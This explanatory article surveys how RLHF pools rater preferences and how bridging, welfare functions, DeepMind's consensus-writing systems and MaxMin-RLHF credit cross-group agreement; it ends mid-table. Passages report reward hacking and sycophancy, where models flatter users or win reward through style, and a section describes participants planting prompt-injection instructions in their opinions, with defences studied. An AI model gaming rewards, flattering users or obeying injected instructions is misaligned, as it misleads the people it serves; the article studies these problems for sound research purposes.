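# Rewarding agreement across opposing groups in AI training

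## Why averaged human ratings favour the majority, and what crediting agreement changes

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company then adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually combines all raters' judgements into a single score. When raters split into camps, the score tends to favour the larger one.

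Several newer methods give an output credit for winning support from people who normally disagree, which researchers call bridging. Some bridging methods train a model, while others only choose among finished texts. For example, Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) selects which user-written notes to show under a post. Both kinds of method change the reward signal, which is the number that training or selection maximizes.

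### From paired comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a rater choosing the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer collects many such comparisons and fits a reward model to them. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r, which predicts how highly people would rate that answer.

Comparisons are not numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

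P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of about 0.4 gives the answer with the higher reward a 60% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The last step trains the chatbot against the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

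This step can make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often. The trained model then gives the majority's answer 60% of the time if β is 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time if β is 10.

### How a single reward model hides disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for noise in raters' choices but not for groups of raters with different preferences. If 60 out of 100 comparisons favour an answer, the fit is the same whether every rater wavered or 60 people firmly preferred that answer and 40 the other. Yet *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out in its review of the annotation literature that disagreement among raters often reflects ambiguity in the text or a real difference in values.

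*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) generalises the problem using the term "hidden context", which means anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives as input, such as the rater's identity. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but deprives the poorer ones of information they badly need.

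In their main theorem, Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that when raters differ, the fitted rewards put answers in exactly the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating another answer drawn from the pool.

At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal that answer's average win rate in the data, because otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so sorting answers by reward gives the same order as sorting them by win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, so the new step was applying it to raters with hidden differences.

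The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for every answer. Real reward models share parameters across all answers, which makes their rankings worse in one respect. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Borda scores also don't reflect how much people care. In a version of the Pell Grant case with invented numbers, mentioning the grant makes the answer one unit less useful to each of 80 better-off students and 20 units more useful to each of 20 poorer students. Total usefulness rises by 320 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant. If students had given numerical ratings instead, an ordinary regression would have recovered the average and favoured mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that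 no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. They also warned that a system that caters to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps the disagreement visible by giving each answer a spread of scores instead of one number. They tested it on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without labels showing which. An ordinary reward model fitted to the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The team then scored each answer by the very bottom of its spread, so that an answer had to look acceptable under nearly every standard. The rate fell to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2%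 to 66.2%. Without this cautious scoring, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from the rule for combining conflicting judgements, not from representing the conflict alone.

### Whose opinions current reward models favour

The theory predicts that reward models will favour the majority of raters, who may be very different from the majority of users. Measurements of actual reward models are less clear-cut.

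*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on American opinion-survey questions. It converted each model's rewards for the answer options into shares and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order in which groups matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Telling a model to judge as a member of a given group barely changed its judgements. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may differ.

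Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, found what looks like a lean in another direction. They tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges, and found strong secular leanings, whereas about 54% of the roughly 94,000 World Values Survey respondents they drew on fall on the traditional side. The two findings are compatible because one study ranks American demographic groups and the other places models on a worldwide map of values, and the studies used mostly different models. But neither supports a simple claim that reward models side with the majority of humanity.

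A reward model's leanings come from the language model it is built on as well as from its raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Across ten leading open reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, so a perfectly balanced panel of raters would not remove it.

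Averages can hide problems in testing as well as in training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for social bias in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. Leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotyped text about gender and occupation, so an overall bias score near zero meant only that these opposite biases had cancelled out.

A chatbot may learn only part of a reward model's bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt contained a white or male marker. Much of that gap is a constant bonus, which has no effect under GRPO, a training algorithm that only compares responses to the same prompt. An extra reward for responses tailored to the group in the prompt does affect training, because it teaches the chatbot to answer different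 groups differently.

None of these five studies isolates the effect of pooling. *Hidden Consensus* cites more relevant work by Ali and colleagues (2026), in which the make-up of the rater pool and the handling of disagreement both changed how the trained model behaved. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority-vote labels in a hate-speech dataset seem to produce models that are overconfident specifically on the posts that divided the annotators, but whether this extends to RLHF is an untested hypothesis. With three annotators per post, a two-to-one split may also just mean that someone misread the post. The mathematics of pooling is secure, but how much pooling contributes to any particular model's leanings remains unknown.

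### Three outputs, two groups

A small example shows what changes when a scheme credits agreement. Group A makes up 60% of the population and group B 40%. Each group gives each output an approval score between 0 and 1.

| Output | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Population mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.65** | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.30 |
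| Z | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | **0.35** |

Standard RLHF trains the reward model only on comparisons. Members of A prefer X to Z and Z to Y, while members of B have the reverse order. X wins 60% of its comparisons, Z 50% and Y 40%, so the reward model ranks X highest, even though the 40% of people in B score it at 0.20.

We add a mediocre fourth output, W, which A scores at 0.60 and B at 0.40. Everyone prefers Z to W. Z now wins two thirds of its comparisons and X still wins 60%, so Z ranks first even though a majority prefers X to Z.

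The Borda count is therefore not plain majority rule. Halpern and colleagues stress that it tends to reward broadly acceptable answers and rank polarising ones lower, which is also why its critics complain of blandness. But in ordinary RLHF, this credit for agreement depends on which other answers happened to be in the pool. Adding near-copies of an existing answer can also shift the rewards. And many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote, which, as Halpern and colleagues note, turns the rule into one that counts head-to-head victories. Under that rule, X ranks first again because it beats all three rivals.

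Bridging methods replace the accident with an explicit choice of social welfare function, a rule for combining the scores of several people or groups into one. The table's last three columns show three such rules, and adding W does not change the winner under any of them.

The population mean values total approval and is indifferent to who supplies it. A's enthusiasm for X pays for B's dislike.

The minimum scores each output by the approval of the group that likes it least. The max-min rule chooses the output with the highest minimum, and MaxMin-RLHF uses this rule as a training objective. Under max-min, protecting the worst-served group takes priority over everything else. Moving from Y to Z would raise A's approval by 0.15 and lower B's by 0.05, but max-min ranks Y above Z and would do so even if A gained far more.

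The product, also known as Nash welfare, depends on proportional changes in scores. Moving from Y to Z raises A's score by 27% and lowers B's by 9%, so the product is higher for Z. For a given mean, the product is still lower when scores are uneven. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A score near zero from any group pulls the product towards zero, which gives each group a near-veto.

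Calculating either the minimum or the product requires information that RLHF datasets often lack. If each rater contributes a single comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell such populations apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

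### Majority support, bridging, compromise and repeated answers

"Agreement" can mean several things that a reward designer has to distinguish. Majority support measures how many people support an item. Bridging scores an item by its support among people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes does this by estimating how much of a note's support the raters' viewpoints cannot explain. An item with 90% support gets a low bridging score if the other 10% are an entire opposing camp.

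In a negotiated compromise, the parties or a mediator change a text until each side can accept it, and usually each side gives something up. The result may have no enthusiasts, only people who prefer it to a continued dispute. Bridging involves no bargaining, and two camps may like the same note simply because it links to a good source.

Agreement among copies of one model serves another purpose, which is to find correct answers. In self-consistency, a developer samples the same model many times and takes the most common answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared this with agreement among a panel of independently trained models, using one pool of twelve candidate solutions per problem. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, self-consistency picked a correct solution 36.7% of the time and the panel 56.7%. Copies repeat each other's mistakes, so they can agree confidently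 on a wrong answer. Independently trained models can also make the same mistakes, and on one broad multiple-choice test they all gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of questions.

This resembles bridging, because agreement is more informative when it comes from sources that could easily have differed. But a contest problem has a right answer, while support from both camps for a political statement shows only that both find it acceptable, and both can be mistaken.

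### Who counts as a group

Anyone designing a scheme that credits agreement has to decide how to define the groups and how to combine their scores. How the groups are defined gets less attention but can matter just as much.

In the example, Z would have the highest mean if A's share of the population fell below about 55%. The minimum and the product ignore population shares, so a group of 2% counts as much as a group of 98%, and the designer's choice of which groups to recognise becomes crucial. If the designer splits B into three subgroups with identical opinions, B's scores enter the product three times and, although nobody has changed their mind, the winner changes from Z to Y.

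A designer can define groups by recorded demographics, by what raters say about themselves, or by patterns in their past ratings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, and relies on PRISM, which does. Even good records may describe the wrong division. In the Pell Grant case, the relevant division is by income, and a scheme that balanced political parties would miss it.

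Almost any way of forming groups will also turn up differences between them. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) grouped paper abstracts by academic discipline and tested eight reward models on them. In every model, average rewards differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. The study assumes that abstracts from all disciplines are equally good. Even if they are, few people would want a chatbot's political answers to depend on whether physicists and economists both approve of them. Someone still has to decide which of the differences found by statistics should count.

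### How models and raters can game the signal

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Both the model being trained and the people who supply the ratings can do it.

A model can gain reward through sycophancy, the familiar problem of telling users what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) traces it to reward models that score a revised answer higher purely because it gives in to the user. Rewarding cross-group approval can instead encourage answers so vague that neither group finds anything to reject. Ghate and colleagues also found that their models favoured verbose and confident language and tended to follow style over values when the two conflicted. A chatbot could therefore gain reward by changing its style while the substance of its answers stayed as divisive as before.

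Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded from the Borda result that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the four-output pool, Z comes first when everyone answers honestly. If the members of A lie only about W and Z, claiming to prefer W, Z's win rate drops from 67% to 47% and A's favourite, X, wins.

Raters still have an incentive to misreport under a rule that credits agreement. Under the product, if members of B report 0.40 for Z instead of 0.50, their favourite, Y, overtakes it. Under max-min, members of A can get Z by understating their approval of Y. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF and another method for diverse raters, Pessimistic Social Welfare, both reward such misreporting in some cases. It also shows that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, one strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the trained model's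 value to the population to close to zero.

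## Google DeepMind's consensus-writing models and the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built two systems that write statements everyone in a small group might support. Each member writes an opinion on a political question, a language model drafts statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would judge each draft. Because the groups have only four or five people, every member counts separately, and the designers did not have to decide which social groups to recognise.

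### How the 2022 system drafts and selects statements

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues described the first system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They wrote 152 questions about British public policy and used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate 3,500 more. They checked these by hand and kept 2,922.

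In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups. Members first rated a blunt version of the question, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and their ratings showed how divided the group was. Each member then had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.

The generating model received the question and the members' opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The reward model took the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how much that member would agree with it, as a number. For five members and 16 candidates, this gave 80 predictions. A social welfare function then combined each candidate's five predictions into one score, and the group saw the highest-scoring candidate.

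Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions with one adjustable setting, α:

W = [ (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members and uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i. A higher α penalises unequal scores more. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the geometric mean, which ranks candidates in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the minimum. If two members have predicted scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the candidate's combined score is 0.65 at α = 0, 0.60 at α = 1 and 0.55 at α = 2, and it falls towards 0.40 as α increases further.

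### Where the combined score enters

The team fine-tuned the generating model on earlier candidates that participants had rated as high quality, whether or not those participants agreed with them. Filtering by agreement would have narrowed the range of positions in the drafts. The team never trained the generating model to maximise the combined score.

The team trained the reward model on individual participants' agreement ratings. They turned each participant's ratings into pairs of statements, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair that person preferred. This is close to the standard RLHF method, except that the model also receives the person's written opinion, which supplies some of the context that an ordinary reward model lacks when raters disagree.

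The welfare function affected training only indirectly, by determining which candidates participants saw and rated. The team varied α at random while collecting these ratings, so the data covered statements chosen under many different rules. After two rounds of collection and training, the team used the combined score only to pick one of 16 samples.

This arrangement let the team change the welfare function without retraining. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also gives a system fewer chances to exploit a flawed reward model than long training against it would. But the system can't select a draft acceptable to everyone if none of the 16 is.

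### What selection by predicted agreement added

In a test with 224 participants, the full system achieved higher average group agreement than Chinchilla prompted with three worked examples in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. It beat Chinchilla prompted without examples in 82%. These gaps combine the effects of fine-tuning and selection.

To separate the two, the team also tested the fine-tuned model with a single sample and no selection, and it came much closer to the full system. Bakker and colleagues compare the remaining gap to the full system's 59% win rate over a 1.4-billion-parameter version of itself.

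Selection mattered more for unanimity. About half the rounds began with members on different sides of the question. In 41% of those rounds, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The rate was 32% without selection and 32% to 34% for the prompted models, with a margin of about five points either way on each figure. Fine-tuning alone therefore seems not to have increased unanimity.

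Most divided groups still had at least one member who did not agree. In one example, three of four members opposed a ban on smoking at home, while the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. The selected statement supported a ban in public places but not at home. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and the fourth somewhat disagreed. Without selection, the model proposed a ban in homes with children, and only one member agreed. The selected statement had higher mean and minimum agreement, but it matched the majority's position on smoking at home, the question that divided the group.

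Members also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. This was an easy comparison for the system, because the people who wrote those opinions were stating their own views and not looking for agreement.

To test whether the model won high approval simply by writing pleasant statements that would suit any group, the team generated some statements without one or two members' opinions and did not tell the group. Excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the other members did on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but their ratings of writing quality barely differed. The statements therefore depended on the opinions the model was given.

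That dependence can be very uneven. In an example about subsidising house prices, the selected statement copies one member's opinion almost word for word, including a first-person remark about handouts "to the idle". It contains nothing from the only member who opposed subsidies.

### Why changing the welfare function made no measurable difference

In the earlier example, ranking outputs X, Y and Z by mean, minimum and product gave three different winners. Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule mattered in practice. They used each rule to select statements based on predicted ratings, then collected real ratings and scored them by all three rules. The statements selected by each rule should have scored highest on that rule, so those selected by predicted minimum should have had the highest actual minimum.

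No rule showed its expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum than statements selected by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected.

According to the team, selecting by the mean already raised the lowest ratings, so the rules tended to favour similar statements. The reward model's training may also have contributed. One person's comparisons show how much more they like one statement than another, but not whether they are happier overall than someone else. Adding a constant to all of one member's predicted scores never changes which candidate has the highest mean, but it can change whose score determines the choice under the minimum rule. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people.

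The choice of welfare function could still matter with more polarised groups or a wider range of drafts. The groups in this study were small, and the team suspected that the participants were fairly alike.

### The Habermas Machine's simulated election

The second system uses votes instead of combined scores. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

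A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla again writes 16 candidates, and a smaller reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each one. The system uses these predictions only to rank the candidates for each member. It treats each ranking as a ballot and counts the ballots with the Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule.

The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every rival wins. Sometimes no candidate does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates each chain of victories by its weakest win. A finishes above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

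Voting does not require assuming that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for two people. It also prevents members from gaining influence just by expressing stronger feelings and keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

But the Schulze method does not reward bridging. If three of five members rank a statement first, it beats every rival, even if the other two hate it. In the earlier example, the method would choose X, the majority's favourite. Any extra support across a divided group has to come from the drafts or the critique round that follows.

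A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Members write their opinions privately, and the machine returns several initial statements.
2. Members rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
3. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
4. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and members rank again.
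5. Members choose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, while other systems ask for them directly. The machine uses these inferred preferences to decide which drafts people see, but members' own rankings then decide which of those drafts wins.

### Endorsement, critiques and division within groups

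Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 UK adults in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. This comparison did not include a critique round.

Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements more highly. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the team adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

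Critiques improved the statements further. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised winner to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people liked the revision only because they had worked for it, the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

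The team also measured agreement within each group before and after it used the machine. The score is the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Reading other people's views alone did not have this effect. Another 372 participants rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups ended as divided as they began. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Mediation in general may therefore cause the convergence, whether a person or an AI does it.

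### How much weight the minority received

To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For every question, they drew a line between a text that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and placed each opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated how much weight they had to give the minority's opinions to explain the group statement's place on the line.

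Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques moved the text towards the minority, to slightly more than its proportional share. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of their positions. It also shows only which side a text leans towards, not how well it states the minority's reasons.

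Members' opinions, by contrast, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the wording while losing members. The team found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements favouring it.

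A final experiment used a more representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. A slant in the model could cause many separate groups to move the same way, so the team tested for one. They found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved, though the test could have missed a small effect.

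### Vague statements, hidden disagreement and lost conversation

In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's developers accept that selecting for endorsement could produce short, bland statements in large groups. Outside judges did, though, find the machine's statements for small groups more informative than human ones.

For larger groups, the developers propose working in stages. A thousand residents would first sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make errors easier to spot. The developers say this approach needs testing in real settings. Each stage would again favor statements that win endorsement, so it could remove a little more of the substance.

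A detailed consensus statement can still conceal a dispute. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous or use it to justify actions the group never approved. Tessler and colleagues reply that members may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion without sharing every view in it. They add that the Habermas Machine could write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give later negotiations an agenda. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement.

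However, a new prompt would not change how the machine selects statements. A frank description of the dispute would win only if the reward model predicted that members would rank it above smoother drafts. This supports Palomo Hernández's (2025) argument, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

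Other critics object to the aim itself. According to the same summary, Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that technological fixes of this kind take the politics out of public decisions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the website of the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

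Members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to each other. The developers acknowledge that members can therefore miss out on the trust and empathy that grow in face-to-face discussion, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without that trust. But people may be more honest in private. The developers also argue that in-person meetings mainly benefit the people who attend, while a cheaper process could include many more of the people a decision affects. They describe the machine's statements as nonbinding proposals that people can revise or reject.

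Participants in the experiments mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view, but they had all agreed to take part in a paid study. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Respondents did not see any statements written by AI, so the survey measured attitudes to the idea of AI-assisted deliberation and not to its results.

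The 200-person assembly is the closest the original study came to field use. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers list as open questions whether people would take part in good faith when real political stakes were involved, and whether the machine could keep their trust in a political fight. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies participants' limited time as the bottleneck and hands the deliberation to AI representatives, which removes even more of the human exchange that critics want to protect.

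### Building agreement into each word

Both DeepMind systems apply their selection rule to finished drafts, so selection can't remove a slant that all the drafts share. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) instead applies social choice while the text is being written. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the paper treats each token as a collective decision.

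They represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A participant's score for a statement depends on how likely their model would have been to write it:

Uᵢ = β × Σ log πᵢ(next token | text so far)

Here πᵢ is the probability that participant i's model gives to each token, the sum runs over all tokens in the statement, and β is a scaling constant. Each new token changes every participant's score, so the system can check who is worst off at any point in the text.

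Blair and Larson produce a single statement by searching for the text with the highest minimum score. One version, beam search, keeps the four best partial texts at each step and extends them. Another looks four tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Looking ahead partly guards against vagueness. Always picking the safest token may produce a noncommittal statement, but a search that looks further can find a contentious phrase that a later qualification makes acceptable.

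They can prove a fairness guarantee only for a lottery over statements. The lottery sets each possible statement's chance to maximise the product of participants' expected scores, using the probability of the whole statement as the score. The resulting lottery is in what economists call the core, which means that no group of any size can gain by breaking away with its proportional share of the lottery. Two of five participants, for example, would have a two-fifths share, so to gain they would need an alternative that gave each of them at least 2.5 times their current expected score, and at least one of them more than that.

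The guarantee applies before the draw, so the statement drawn may please one side much more than the other. Computing the lottery also requires listing every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson confirmed the result on a toy problem with three choices at each of four steps. For longer texts, they suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, but they prove that this can discard statements far better than any that remain.

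They compared their search methods with the Habermas Machine on three questions from its published data. They scored each statement by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability, and used the highest perplexity among the participants' models. Beam search averaged 2.87 and the four-token lookahead 4.18. Picking the best of four ordinary drafts gave 6.35, a version of the Habermas Machine built from a prompted model gave 9.67, and the original machine's statements gave 15.69.

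These figures are weak evidence of which statements people would prefer. Beam search directly optimised the measure that Blair and Larson used to judge it. Chinchilla generated the original machine's statements but Llama 3.1 scored them, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that this mismatch may explain the machine's poor score. Stock phrases are also easy for almost any model to predict, so the measure could reward the blandness that critics worry about.

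Blair and Larson checked how well this kind of score tracks real opinions, using data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements about it. The model's scores predicted people's ratings better when it saw more of their written opinion, but Blair and Larson called the correlation "still somewhat low" even when it saw the full opinion. A proof about model scores protects people only as far as those scores reflect what they want. Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements as material for discussion until researchers understand the method better.

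The Habermas Machine has the same problem in a milder form. Its reward model was trained on thousands of people's ratings, and Tessler and colleagues found signs that their fine-tuned system outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model of the time. But predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, and an inaccurate prediction in effect miscounts a person's vote. The developers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors.

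### Participants who write instructions to the model

All these systems assume that participants submit sincere opinions. The Habermas Machine's developers warn that people who use it repeatedly could learn which misstatements of their opinions move the result in their favour. Participants can also try to influence the model by including instructions to it in their submissions, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the opinions and its own task as a single text and may treat a participant's sentence as a command.

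Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated such attacks on data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. An attacker may want to amplify one viewpoint, suppress others or redirect the consensus. How well an attack works depends on the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetorical strategy.

The simulated election should offer some protection, because one member's instructions do not change the other members' predicted votes. It cannot help if the instructions have shaped every draft. Gudiño-Rosero's defence therefore starts before the vote, by trying to detect injected instructions and converting opinions into a structured form. It also uses reinforcement learning to train the model to resist instructions that get through.

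## Reward models for separate groups: MaxMin-RLHF and its alternatives

DeepMind's systems predict each participant's reaction separately, which is practical for a group of five but not for a chatbot with millions of users. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting raters into a few groups, fitting a reward model to each group and training the chatbot to please whichever group currently scores it lowest. Later researchers changed how the method learns about small groups, or dropped the groups and used rules from voting theory.

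### Why one reward model cannot fit opposing groups

Suppose group u makes up a share η(u) of the raters and picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability p(u). Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward model, given enough data, learns the blend:

p = Σ η(u) × p(u)

If 80% of raters choose answer 1 nine times in ten and the other 20% choose it one time in ten, the model learns a 74% probability that a rater will choose answer 1.

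The team then proved a lower limit on how much a group loses by using the shared chatbot instead of one trained for that group alone. The limit is proportional to ε × (1 − η(u)). With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities (0.8 in this example). Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose the most.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than that name suggests because it only compares the shared chatbot with a private one for each group. If two groups want opposite answers, no single chatbot can give both their ideal, even one trained by max-min. The theorem shows that pooling hurts minorities, but not how much of the loss any other rule can recover.

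### How MaxMin-RLHF finds groups and trains the chatbot

Preference datasets rarely say which group a rater belongs to, so the method learns the groups and their reward models together. The developer chooses the number of groups and then repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's past choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

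This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for finding hidden groups. The chatbot π then trains on this objective:

maximise over π: min over u of E[ r(u, x, y) ] − λ × drift(π)

Here r(u, x, y) is group u's reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and the chatbot's answers. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with weight λ. At each training step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward, finds the lowest and makes an ordinary RLHF update using that group's reward model. When that group's average rises above another group's, the algorithm switches to whichever group is now lowest.

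### What the MaxMin-RLHF experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. However, each group barely cared about the quality the other preferred, so the two were not really in conflict. The experiment shows that pooling preferences can leave a minority unsatisfied even when satisfying it would hardly hurt the majority.

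The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each of three tests had 60 simulated users, split equally between two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group.

The team also fitted single reward models to the combined choices of two groups, varying the groups' relative sizes. With equal numbers, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, worse than guessing.

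The final comparison measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's:

| Training method | Test 1, groups A / B | Test 2, groups A / B | Test 3, groups A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
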